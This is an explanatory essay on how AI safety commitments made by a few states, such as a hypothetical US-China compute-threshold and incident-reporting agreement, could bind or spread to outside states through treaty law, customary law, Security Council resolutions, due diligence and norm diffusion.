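# How AI safety commitments made by a few states spread to other states or stay confined to their members

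## What does it mean for an AI safety commitment to bind some states and not others?

An AI safety commitment is a government's promise about its own conduct that aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) from causing serious harm. A government may promise to test powerful AI systems before companies release them, to warn other governments of accidents, or to keep a human in charge of certain weapons. Some of these promises have legal force, but many are only political. Most start with a few states, although the harm could come from anywhere. A model that helps a terrorist design a pathogen is just as dangerous if its developer works in a country that promised nothing. What a commitment among a few states means for the others depends first on what kind of commitment it is.

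### Treaties, declarations, pledges and clubs

The most formal kind of commitment is a treaty. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, which contains the basic rules on treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". A protocol, pact or memorandum is therefore a treaty if the states meant it to create legal obligations.

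Governments that join a political declaration do not mean to create legal duties, although the text can look much like a treaty. A government that ignores the declaration may lose the trust of the others, but it breaks no law. A unilateral pledge is a promise that one state makes without getting a promise in return. Most of these pledges are political too, but some are legally binding. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France had legally bound itself through public statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

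A club rule is a rule that a group of states sets for its own members and backs with a benefit it can withhold from everyone else, such as access to a technology or a market. This benefit makes the group a club, whether its members have signed a treaty or their officials have little more than an understanding.

States often sign a treaty before they consent to be bound by it. A minister or diplomat signs the text, and the government then seeks approval at home, in many countries from the legislature. The state consents to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty. Until then it is a signatory but not a party. International law requires a signatory not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose while ratification is pending, but the signatory does not yet have to carry out the terms. States can also agree that signature alone is enough to bind them, as they often do for simpler agreements.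 A state that has neither signed nor ratified is an outsider. Political declarations have no ratification stage, so signing is the last formal step a government can take.

### Four questions about any commitment

Whether a state has signed something turns out to be a poor guide to most of what one would like to know about it. It helps to keep four questions apart:

- Whom does the commitment bind? For a treaty this is a question of law, and the usual answer is the parties.
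- Who may complain of a breach? A legal complaint is more than criticism: the complaining state may demand that the breach stop and may claim a remedy. Normally only the states to which the others owe the duty can do this, although there are a few duties, called obligations *erga omnes*, that states owe to all states together.
- Who behaves as the commitment requires? This is a matter of fact, whatever the state's reasons and whether or not it ever promised anything.
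- Whom can others inspect? A state may keep a promise and still refuse to let anyone check, or admit inspectors who then catch it cheating.

Whether a treaty legally binds a state is a separate question from whether the state complies or admits inspectors, as North Korea shows. It joined the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, and in 2003 it announced that it was leaving. Whether the treaty still binds it is disputed. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a study of how an AI treaty might end, notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. If the withdrawal failed, other parties can complain of a breach of the treaty; if it succeeded, they need another legal ground, such as a UN Security Council resolution. North Korea's conduct is not in doubt,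 since it has tested nuclear weapons repeatedly since 2006 and expelled the international inspectors in 2009.

### How a commitment spreads

A commitment can spread beyond its first members in three ways. First, it can become legally binding on states that never signed it, which can happen when a rule becomes part of customary international law, the unwritten law that binds states generally. Second, membership can grow as more states ratify the treaty, endorse the declaration or join the club. Third, a government outside the group can copy the rule into its own law or practice without accepting any duty towards the original members, and it can drop the rule when it likes.

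A count of signatures measures only how membership grows. It misses legal duties that have come to bind non-members, and non-members that have adopted the same rule domestically. It also counts a signatory that ignores its promise the same as one that keeps it, and a state with no AI industry the same as one that hosts the leading developers.

Similar rules in different places do not prove that one government imitated another. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article on the website of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), describes several such rules. California requires AI developers to report "critical safety incidents", New York's RAISE Act gives them about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks also call for rapid reporting. No treaty connects these rules, so counting signatures would not reveal the similarity. The article describes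 the rules as emerging independently, and if that is right, the governments may have reached the same solution to the same problem without imitating one another. The article also points to similar reporting practices in aviation, nuclear power and public health, which governments could have drawn on separately. To call this spread, one would want some sign that the later government had considered the earlier rule, such as borrowed wording or an official's account.

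### Chips, compute and thresholds

Much of the discussion of AI agreements concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. A developer creates such a system, or model, by training it, which means using computers to process enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves.

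AI developers install specialised processors, called AI chips, by the thousand in data centres. Companies need these chips both to build a model and to run it for users, as 80,000 Hours explains in *China's AI runs on American chips*. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, builds the most advanced machines for making the chips. Chips are a convenient target for anyone who wants to limit AI because, unlike ideas and software, they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain.

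Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. The total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each chip performs in a second, times the length of the training run in seconds. Suppose a chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and developers get 40% of that in practice. With 30,000 such chips, a developer would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 96 days.

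A compute threshold is a point on this scale above which some rule applies. Several governments have chosen similar thresholds. According to the GCSP article, South Korea's AI Framework Act uses roughly 10²⁶ FLOP as a reference point, together with a system's capabilities and its effect on society, and a framework from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, has a separate tier for advanced systems near that level. The article also reports that the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, has proposed an international band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, combined with evidence of what the model can do.

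A compute threshold is useful because a developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before it starts training a model, while nobody knows exactly what the model can do until it exists. But compute is only a rough measure of capability. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes compute estimates and a capability index that combines many tests. It estimates that Grok 3, from the American company xAI, used 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and gives it an index score of 138.7. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, scores 139.3 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly ninety times less. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 with an estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative. On these figures, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP based only on compute would have covered Grok 3 but not GPT-5, which is considerably stronger.

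Finke also argues that a cap on training compute would not halt progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving models under it. Any fixed limit would therefore need regular revision, and the parties to an agreement would have to agree on each change.

### Why two states might go first

The United States leads in frontier AI and China comes second. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, in data through December 2025. In April 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind. In late 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the gap could grow to nine months as the United States tightens controls on chips and American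 companies make their models harder to copy. This projection from a trade publication deserves less weight than the two measurements.

The American lead looks smaller when measured by test scores. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on LiveBench, a set of tests on which DeepSeek's latest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. This need not contradict the estimates in months, since a small difference in scores can take months to close. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that comparing release dates understates the American lead, because American companies often hold back their best models for internal use, and adds about two months to the estimate to account for this. The rankings of individual models also change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in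 the world in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

On any of these figures, a first agreement between very few states looks plausible. Two governments have authority over the developers of most models near the frontier, so a rule they both accepted would cover much of the activity that worries people. Two governments also have fewer interests to reconcile than a hundred. There are some signs of willingness too. The GCSP article reports that in May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists.

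An agreement between the United States and China is plausible, but it may not be likely. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, and getting no clear answer. A government that regards every lead as too small will be reluctant to accept a limit on its own developers. A compute threshold could also burden the two countries unevenly. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times the compute of their Chinese rivals, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a large Chinese model from 2025, used only 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP might at first constrain mostly American developers. An agreement could also include more than two states. Finke assumes one between China and all the members of NATO.

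### An invented agreement between two states

An invented example makes the distinctions easier to apply. Two leading states, A and B, agree:

(a) to report serious AI incidents to each other within 72 hours; and

(b) to train no model above a set compute threshold before an agreed safety test.

This agreement is hypothetical and does not describe the real incident channel between the United States and China, but its elements are familiar. The 72-hour window is the same as in New York's law. A and B could define "serious incidents" using the list in the GCSP article, which includes the theft of a model's weights, an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm, and a significant loss of control over a system. Promise (b) is stricter than most existing practice. For example, the American executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary framework in which developers give the government up to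 30 days of access before release, whereas (b) requires a test before training goes past the line.

Suppose that the agreement is a treaty both states have ratified, and that they owe its duties only to each other. A third state, C, has signed nothing but has put the same threshold and test into its own law. Now suppose that a company from B secretly trains a model past the threshold in a rented data centre in a fourth country, D. This is plausible. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives, to train a model on about 300 rented servers. For promise (b), the answers are as follows.

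| State | Does the agreement bind it? | May it complain of a breach? | Does it behave as (b) requires? | Can others inspect it on site? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a party that keeps its word | Yes | Yes, against B | Yes | Only if the agreement provides for it |
| B, a party whose company trains abroad | Yes | Yes, against A | No | Only if the agreement provides for it |
| C, an outsider with the same rule at home | No | No | Yes | Only with its consent |
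| D, an outsider that hosts the data centre | No | No | No | Only with its consent |

The entry for B's behaviour depends on how (b) is worded. If (b) covers only training on a party's own territory, B has complied with the wording, but the dangerous model still exists. If it covers a party's companies wherever they work, B is in breach, but the evidence is in a country that has no obligations to A and can refuse entry to A's inspectors.

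The commitment would have three parties instead of two if D later joined. It would still have two if ten more states copied C's law instead, even if developers in all ten then had to test their models before crossing the line.

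## When can a rule bind a state that never agreed to it?

In the invented agreement between A and B, the secret training run took place in D, a country that had made no commitments. A generally cannot say that D broke the rules, because under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for an outside state without its consent. If two governments could impose duties on a third, powerful governments would presumably do so routinely.

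Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty generally doesn't bind states that haven't joined it, no matter how many others have or how sensible the treaty is. The Council of Europe's AI convention, for instance, binds only the states that ratify it. But an outside state can be bound by a treaty rule if it consents in writing or if the rule becomes customary law. Lawyers also point to peremptory norms, treaties that settle the status of a territory, and decisions of the UN Security Council. Several of these exceptions rest on consent given earlier or in another form.

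### Consent in writing

Under Article 35, a state outside a treaty takes on an obligation from it if the parties intended a provision to create that obligation and the state expressly accepts it in writing. In a letter to both governments, D could accept the safety test in promise (b) for every data centre on its territory without accepting the incident reports in promise (a). A and B would have to redraft (a) before D could accept it, because they promised to report only to each other.

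C's own law matches (b), but that does not count as consent. C has accepted nothing under Article 35 and can repeal the law next year. If it had accepted in writing, Article 37 would make the obligation much harder to drop, because A, B and C would normally all have to agree to any change. A state can also bind itself without a treaty, as France did with its public statements on nuclear testing, but only if it clearly intends to.

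Giving outsiders rights is easier, since Article 36 presumes that they assent. A and B could entitle any state endangered by a serious AI incident to the same 72-hour warning. Outsiders would not need to sign anything, and they could complain if they never got the warning. A state that used the right would have to meet the treaty's conditions, such as keeping technical details secret. Such conditions are only a modest way to get outsiders to follow a rule, since they can always do without the warnings.

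### Customary law

A treaty rule can bind states that never accepted it mainly by becoming part of customary international law. The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, explains in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* that a customary rule requires a general practice among states and acceptance of that practice as law (*opinio juris*). Once formed, the rule binds all states, with a few exceptions.

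Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty rule can bind states outside the treaty if it becomes customary law. The Convention's own rules are an example. The United Nations lists 119 parties to it. The United States signed it but never ratified it, yet the American government treats many of its provisions as customary law.

The usual test comes from the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969). Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed with West Germany by equidistance, which means drawing a boundary whose every point is equally far from the nearest coasts. Because the German coast curves inward, this would have left West Germany with a small share. The method came from a 1958 treaty that West Germany had signed but not ratified, so Denmark and the Netherlands argued that it had since become custom. The Court disagreed. In the *North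 Sea Continental Shelf cases* it set three conditions for a treaty rule to become custom:

- The provision must be "of a fundamentally norm-creating character", meaning that it could serve as the basis of a general rule.
- State practice must be extensive and virtually uniform, and it must include the states whose interests the rule specially affects.
- States must follow the practice because they believe the law requires it.

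Equidistance did badly on all three. The 1958 treaty made it a fallback for states that could not agree on a boundary, and let parties opt out of it. Denmark and the Netherlands could cite only about fifteen boundaries, and more than half of the states involved were parties to the treaty or soon became parties. Those states were probably just applying the treaty, so their boundaries were little evidence of what other states thought the law was. The Court did accept, however, that very wide and representative participation in a treaty might be enough, even if little time had passed, as long as the specially affected states took part.

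In the promises of A and B, a fixed number of FLOP would probably fail the first condition, because it needs regular revision and so looks more like a technical setting than a general rule of law. A duty to test a dangerous model before training it further is a better candidate. Similarly, promise (a), under which two rivals report to each other within 72 hours, cannot apply to everyone as it stands, but a duty to warn any state endangered by an incident could.

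The second condition is harder to apply because it is unclear which states AI rules specially affect. If they are the states that host the leading developers, A and B matter most, and almost nothing could become custom against their wishes. If they are the states that an accident would harm, they include nearly every state. Either way, A and B reporting to each other is weak evidence of custom, for the same reason that the boundaries drawn by treaty parties were weak evidence in 1969.

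C's law is better evidence, since no treaty required C to pass it. But a parliament that passes a safety law because it thinks the law is wise has not accepted an international duty. The existing incident-reporting rules in California, New York and China have this problem, since there is no sign that the officials behind them thought international law required such rules.

### Objecting in time

A state can try to exempt itself from an emerging customary rule by becoming a persistent objector. According to the Commission, the state must object clearly while the rule is still forming and make its objection known to other states. The rule then does not apply to that state for as long as it maintains the objection.

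Nuclear-armed states have tried to keep a ban on nuclear weapons from binding them through customary law. In 2017 a large group of states without nuclear weapons adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans even possessing them. The United States, Britain and France immediately announced that they would never join. In October 2018 the same three, with China and Russia, declared that the treaty would not bind them and that they accepted no claim that it contributes to customary law. India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The treaty does not bind these states anyway, because they are not parties to it, but their objection to the claim about custom protects them if a customary ban ever emerges.

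Persistent objection exempts a state from a rule that has formed among other states. Opposition to a ban on nuclear weapons is an imperfect example, because a general rule probably won't form while the states it would specially affect reject it. In 1996 the International Court of Justice considered whether custom already prohibited the use of nuclear weapons as such, and found that the continuing practice of deterrence stood in the way.

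AI rules would probably follow the same pattern. If the United States or China rejected (b), its objection might stop the rule from forming at all. D's objection would more likely exempt only D, and only if D noticed in time that a rule was forming. Since objecting takes little more than repeating a statement at each meeting, a customary rule on training could end up with exemptions for exactly the countries that rent out data centres. A duty to warn others of incidents would attract fewer objections, though governments that value secrecy might still object.

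### Peremptory norms

Objecting to a peremptory norm, also called *jus cogens*, is generally thought not to exempt a state from it. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention defines such a norm as one that the international community of states as a whole accepts as permitting no derogation, so states cannot agree among themselves to set it aside. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. Under Article 64, a new peremptory norm ends any existing treaty that conflicts with it.

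Few norms are peremptory. Asada's 2025 proposal for new work by the Commission, *Identification and legal consequences of obligations erga omnes in international law*, lists those that the International Court of Justice has recognised. They include the prohibitions of genocide and torture, and the right of peoples to self-determination under foreign occupation. Asada also notes that courts have hardly ever declared a treaty void for conflicting with a peremptory norm.

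Neither half of the invented agreement is close to meeting this standard. A and B could agree to drop the 72-hour deadline or raise the threshold, and nobody would think international law forbade the change. Peremptory norms apply to some uses of AI because they prohibit acts regardless of the tool used. A government that used an AI system to commit genocide would be breaking international law with or without an AI treaty.

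### Treaties that settle the status of a place

Some lawyers argue that a treaty can create an objective regime, a status for a territory that every state must respect. Their usual example is the Antarctic Treaty. In 1959 twelve states agreed to reserve Antarctica for peaceful purposes, ban nuclear explosions there and freeze territorial claims. The twelve included every state with a claim and the main states doing research on the continent. More than fifty states are now parties, and outsiders have mostly treated the arrangement as settled.

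But this may show only that outsiders had no reason to object, and Malaysia did object. In the 1980s it attacked the Antarctic Treaty in the UN General Assembly as the arrangement of a privileged few. It joined in 2011, which would have been less necessary if the treaty had already bound it. The drafters of the Vienna Convention considered a special article on objective regimes and left it out. Even the Antarctic Treaty's provision on outsiders places the duty on the parties, who promise to make appropriate efforts so that nobody acts against the treaty's purposes.

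Lawyers use the phrase *erga omnes* both for this idea and for duties that states owe to everyone, so the two are easy to confuse and are better kept apart. *Obligations Erga Omnes as Multilateral Obligations in International Law* (Féliz de Jesús, 2012) treats the general effects of such regimes as a separate topic.

Even if objective regimes exist, they are a poor fit for AI. The original Antarctic parties could claim some authority over the place they regulated, but A and B have none over D's territory. A developer can also train a model wherever there are enough chips and electricity, so (b) is not tied to any one place, and (a) does not concern a place at all. Such a regime might help with a single shared facility, such as an international testing centre, but the host would have to consent anyway.

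### Orders from the Security Council

A UN Security Council decision is the quickest way to bind nearly every state. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Council's decisions, so by joining the UN a state may already have consented to a rule it doesn't know about. Under Article 103, Charter obligations prevail over those in other treaties.

The UN Security Council usually acts on a particular crisis, but in 2004 it used its power to bind states for something closer to legislation. Resolution 1540 requires every state to refuse support to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against such attempts and against assisting or financing them, and must control related materials. These duties have no end date and apply even to states that never joined the treaties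 on these weapons.

Several governments thought the Council had gone too far because its fifteen members were making law for every state. Pakistan, then a Council member, raised this objection but still voted for the resolution. The resolution is also fairly loose, since it requires "appropriate effective" laws but leaves the details to each government. The committee that follows its implementation relies mostly on states' own reports and cannot force a state to open its laboratories.

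Resolution 1540 already covers part of the problem of AI misuse. A state must outlaw a terrorist's attempt to build a biological weapon, whether or not a chatbot helped. But the resolution does not mention the training of AI models, and reading (b) into it would be a stretch.

A new Security Council resolution could impose (b) on every state, including D, and could extend (a) by requiring all states to report serious incidents to a UN body. The Council would first have to find a threat to international peace, and the resolution would need nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. If A and B were the United States and China, they would hold two of the five vetoes, which makes this route more realistic than it would be for any other pair. The resolution would be much less effective against A or B, since either could veto any measure to enforce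 the rule against it.

### Duties owed to everyone

An obligation *erga omnes* ("towards all") is one that a state owes to all other states. The term is often misread to mean that the obligation binds every state, but treaties and custom determine which states are bound. Jackson and Paddeu (2026), in *Erga omnes and erga omnes partes obligations*, also describe a narrower kind, the obligation *erga omnes partes*, which a party to a treaty owes to all the other parties. In both cases, a state that is owed the obligation can demand that a breach stop, even if the breach has not harmed it.

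The Court took a long time to accept this. In the 1960s Ethiopia and Liberia brought a case against South Africa over its rule in South West Africa, now Namibia. Chow (2021) recounts in *On Obligations Erga Omnes Partes* that the judges split evenly in 1966, and the Court ruled on its president's casting vote that the two states had no legal right of their own to enforce South Africa's duties towards the inhabitants. The Court said that a right to sue in the public interest "is not known to international law as it stands at present".

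Four years later, in *Barcelona Traction*, the Court took a different line, though it did not need to do so to decide the case. Belgium had sued Spain over losses to Belgian shareholders in a company incorporated in Canada, and it lost because the company was not Belgian. The Court distinguished the duties a state owes to another state from those it owes to the international community as a whole, and said that every state has a legal interest in the second kind. Its examples of that kind came from the prohibitions of aggression and genocide and from basic human rights, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination.

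No state won a case on something like this basis until 2012, when the Court decided *Belgium v. Senegal*. Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad, was living in Senegal, and Belgium wanted Senegal to prosecute him for torture or extradite him. The Court held that any party to the Convention against Torture could demand that another party comply, without showing a special interest. It applied the same reasoning to the Genocide Convention in *The Gambia v. Myanmar*. The Gambia had suffered no direct harm from the alleged genocide of the Rohingya, but in 2022 the Court confirmed that it could bring the case because both states were parties to the convention.

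So neither case applied a treaty to a state that had not joined it. Belgium could bring a claim against Senegal, and The Gambia against Myanmar, because both states in each case were parties to the treaty at issue.

Even a state with the right to complain can go to court only if both sides have accepted the court's jurisdiction. Asada's list includes a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo brought against Rwanda. The Court accepted that the ban on genocide is a duty owed to all, but it dismissed the case because Rwanda had not consented to its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so unless an AI agreement provided for a court, most complaints against them would remain diplomatic.

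The label matters little for the current agreement, because with two parties each owes its duties only to the other. If eight more states joined and one member secretly trained a model past the threshold, the other nine would want to know who could act. Asada points out that the Commission classifies disarmament duties as interdependent, meaning that each party's restraint depends on everyone else's and a breach injures all of them. A limit on training looks similar, so all nine might count as injured states, which can claim more than uninjured ones. Incident reporting is less clear, since a state that is not warned about an accident on another continent may not have lost anything.

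The parties could not leave the matter to the Court, because the Court has not made clear how it identifies such duties. Chen (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, reports legal scholar Priya Urs's criticism that the Court has used three different approaches. Sometimes it relies on the states' common interest in compliance, and sometimes on the importance of the rights at stake. At other times it seems to rely on the fact that nobody else could enforce the duty, as when a government abuses its own people. A duty might pass one of these tests and fail another. Incident reporting, for example, serves a common interest but hardly protects a right as important as freedom from torture.

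The Court also has not said whether all the duties in a treaty are owed to every other party or only some are. One judge in *Belgium v. Senegal* compared the idea of such duties to "a rabbit from a magician's hat", and some of the critics Chow cites fear vigilantism if any state can act against any other. The drafters of an AI treaty could avoid most of this uncertainty by specifying which duties each party owes to all the others and who may bring a complaint.

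### What the climate opinion says about non-parties

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice gave an advisory opinion on states' obligations concerning climate change. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they carry a lot of weight as statements of the law. This one is the Court's fullest recent account of how duties under a treaty relate to duties that exist outside it.

The Court found that custom obliges every state to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. It held that states owe this duty to all other states (*erga omnes*) because they share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. It also held that parties to the climate treaties owe their treaty duties to all other parties (*erga omnes partes*). Any state may therefore complain about a breach of the customary duty, but only parties may complain about a breach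 of a treaty. A state that has not suffered harm can demand that the breach stop and that the offender compensate the victims, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

According to Chen, this was the first time the Court expressly confirmed that states may invoke responsibility for breaches of customary duties owed to all. Its earlier decisions had concerned treaties. Jackson and Paddeu welcome the finding, which they say lawyers had broadly expected, but note that the reasoning is brief. The Court first describes all the obligations under the climate treaties as *erga omnes partes*, then in the next paragraph refers only to "the main mitigation obligations". Chen suggests that this may be the start of a new test based on whether a duty is one of a treaty's main ones. That would probably include an AI treaty's safety-testing duty but not its required format for incident reports.

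The Court said that customary obligations on climate are the same for all states, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. It did not hold that the treaties bind non-parties, but it said that the general practice of states in line with the treaties helps to show what custom requires. A non-party that co-operates with the parties as fully as a party would may, in certain instances, be considered to have met its customary duties. A non-party that does not co-operate in this way has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies meet those duties. The question of whether a non-party meets its customary duties now arises for the United States, whose second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect in January 2026.

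This gives a treaty some influence over states that have not joined it. A government outside the climate treaties has no treaty duty to submit a national climate plan every five years, but without something comparable, it will find it harder to show that it is taking reasonable care. The Court also said that parties do not automatically satisfy customary law by complying with the treaties.

All of this depends on a customary duty underlying the treaty. Such a duty exists for the climate. Before A and B could argue that D must follow their AI agreement or justify not following it, they would need to identify a customary duty that applies to AI.

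### Does due diligence already cover AI?

The best candidate is the duty of due diligence against cross-border harm, which requires a state to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. This duty is older than the environmental treaties. In the 1941 *Trail Smelter* decision, after fumes from a Canadian smelter had damaged land in the United States, an arbitral tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held more broadly in *Corfu Channel* that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states.

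The climate opinion describes what this duty requires where the environment is concerned, and much of it would suit AI rather well:

- A state must regulate private companies. It answers for its own failure to regulate, so nobody has to prove that the company was acting for the government.
- The standard rises with the probability and the seriousness of the harm. Scientific uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring plausible signs of danger.
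- A state must assess risks in advance and sometimes has to notify and consult the states that might suffer.
- More capable states must do more.
- Current international standards help to show what reasonable care means, and these can include standards that are not legally binding.

On this basis A could make a serious case that D should have supervised the data centre, because a model trained there might enable a cyberattack or an epidemic elsewhere. The agreement between A and B does not bind D, but if C and several other states had adopted the same test, that would be some evidence of what a careful government does. The argument supports (b) and, to a lesser extent, (a), because a government that learns of a dangerous system on its territory may have to warn the states at risk. The argument would also apply to the leading states, whether or not they sign anything.

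The most basic of several objections is that the climate opinion, like most of the cases it relies on, concerns the environment. *Corfu Channel* is broader but covers only acts contrary to another state's rights, and training a model in a rented data centre is not obviously such an act. The nearest precedent outside the environment is cyberspace, where governments have argued for years about whether due diligence is a binding duty. France and the Netherlands say it is, while Britain and Israel have said there is not enough state practice to establish a specific rule. If states cannot agree on such a duty for ordinary cyberattacks, it is hard to claim that they have already accepted one for the training of AI models.

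The evidence of risk is also weaker for AI than for climate change. The Court set a strict standard for climate change because it considered the danger "indisputably established" by the best available science. Experts still disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. A's lawyers could invoke the precautionary approach, under which plausible indications of risk are enough to require some care. This argument may show that D could not ignore the problem, but not that it had to adopt one particular test.

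Even if the duty applies, it does not include the agreement's specific terms. Due diligence is a duty to make reasonable efforts, and the Court left states considerable freedom in how they assess risks. The duty sets no 72-hour deadline or 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, and D might satisfy it by licensing large data centres and asking their customers a few questions. A breach would also not necessarily concern every state. The Court held that the climate duty is *erga omnes*, or owed to all states, because states have a common interest in shared goods such as the atmosphere. An engineered epidemic might fit that reasoning, but an attack on one country's power grid would be an injury to that country.

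It seems reasonable to argue that a state may not ignore a known and serious danger from an AI system on its territory, but premature to claim that custom already requires states to test models before training them past a threshold. A would have particular trouble with the word "knowingly" in *Corfu Channel*, because D could say that it did not know what the company from B was doing with its rented servers. A and B could weaken that defence in advance by sending D the text of their agreement, explaining the danger and telling it which signs of a large training run to look for.

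## Why do some norms spread to outsiders while others stay with their members?

D had no legal duty to stop the secret training run on its territory, and most outsiders to an AI agreement will be in the same position. Governments still follow many rules that they have no legal duty to follow. They also stay out of agreements that would benefit everyone if everyone joined. Political scientists have mostly studied the first kind of behaviour, and economists the second.

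A norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave, whether or not it is law. A universal norm applies to every state, while a members-only norm applies only among the parties to a treaty or the members of a club. Persuasion, pressure or self-interest sometimes turns a members-only norm into a universal one when the law does not.

### The life cycle of a norm

The best-known account, *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998), divides the life of a norm into three stages. A norm begins with campaigners, called norm entrepreneurs. One was Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. He went on to help found the Red Cross and promote the first Geneva Convention, which protects wounded soldiers and the people who treat them. Campaigners usually have to argue against an older norm. Dunant and his colleagues, for example,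 had to persuade commanders to stop treating captured medical staff as spoils of war.

If enough governments agree, the norm cascades, meaning that other governments adopt it quickly, often without any campaign at home. They do so because the early adopters press them to and because their leaders want to belong. Leaders also want to think well of themselves, and they know that citizens judge a government partly by what other countries say about it. In the last stage, people take the norm for granted. For example, hardly anyone now debates whether medical staff deserve protection in war.

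Women's right to vote spread slowly at first and then much faster. Campaigners took from 1848 to 1930 to persuade twenty states to adopt it, and about 48 more followed in the next twenty years. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home, but after 1930 some did so without that pressure.

Finnemore and Sikkink call the start of the cascade the tipping point and find that it rarely comes before a third of all states have adopted the norm. Today that would be about 65 states. It also matters which states adopt the norm, because some are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. France and Britain were critical to the first Geneva Convention because they fought wars. But a norm can spread without the agreement of every critical state, as the ban on landmines did even though the United States refused to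 join it.

The United States and China are critical to a norm about training frontier models. If sixty-five states without large data centres endorsed the safety test in promise (b), the danger would be almost unchanged. Any government can buy AI tools for policing, so a norm about how police forces use them would depend on many more states, and each would matter less.

The one-third figure is uncertain because it comes from a few cases, mostly famous successes. Finnemore and Sikkink call their hypotheses tentative and say that nobody has explained why norms tip when they do. If cascades rarely start below a third, a norm with ten supporters is probably not about to spread. Passing a third doesn't guarantee a cascade, though, so a norm with seventy supporters may still stall.

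One claim is that norms spread more easily when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and when the chain from act to injury is short. This might explain why the campaign for women's suffrage succeeded while a temperance campaign with many of the same organisers did not. Richard Price disagrees, arguing that chemical weapons are no more terrible than many weapons that remain legal, and that the ban on them benefited from an older norm against poison. On either view, it is hard to persuade states to adopt a compute threshold, since a training run is many steps away from any victim. A norm against AI systems that help people build biological weapons seems more promising because the victims are easy to imagine and a ban on the weapons already exists.

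A norm can exist even while states break it. Excuses are useful evidence of one, since a government has little reason to justify breaking a rule that it thinks nobody holds. If D told A that it had no idea what the rented servers were doing, that would suggest D accepted some expectation that hosts should know, whereas replying that its data centres were its own business would suggest it did not.

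### Why one government copies another

The life cycle describes how fast a norm spreads, but governments can have different reasons for copying each other. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a collection on the spread of free markets and democracy, distinguish four: coercion, competition, learning and emulation. They test these against a fifth possibility, that each government decided independently. The similar incident-reporting rules in California, New York and China showed that this is a serious possibility for AI.

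Coercion means that a powerful state or organisation changes the incentives of a weaker one. The International Monetary Fund does this when it attaches conditions to a loan. A could do it by selling AI chips to D only if D adopted the safety test. Pressure can also be indirect. When the United States and Canada agreed on free trade, Mexico was worse off outside the arrangement and had little choice but to liberalise too, although nobody had to threaten it.

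Competition spreads norms between equals, because a government copies its rivals when it fears losing investment or exports to them. Elkins, Guzman and Simmons found that developing countries were much more likely to sign a treaty protecting foreign investors once their main competitors had signed one. In the same way, D will adopt the test if its customers want tested models. But competition can also spread lax rules. If developers want cheap servers and no scrutiny, D will compete for them by having no test, and its neighbours may drop theirs.

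Governments learn when other countries' results change their beliefs about what works, but they can learn badly. Lee and Strang studied cuts to public-sector employment in rich countries and found that governments responded to evidence that cuts helped the economy but heavily discounted evidence that large public sectors did. AI safety rules are also hard to learn from because a successful test may have no visible effect. A government that hears of no disasters in A cannot easily tell whether the test prevented them or there was never much danger.

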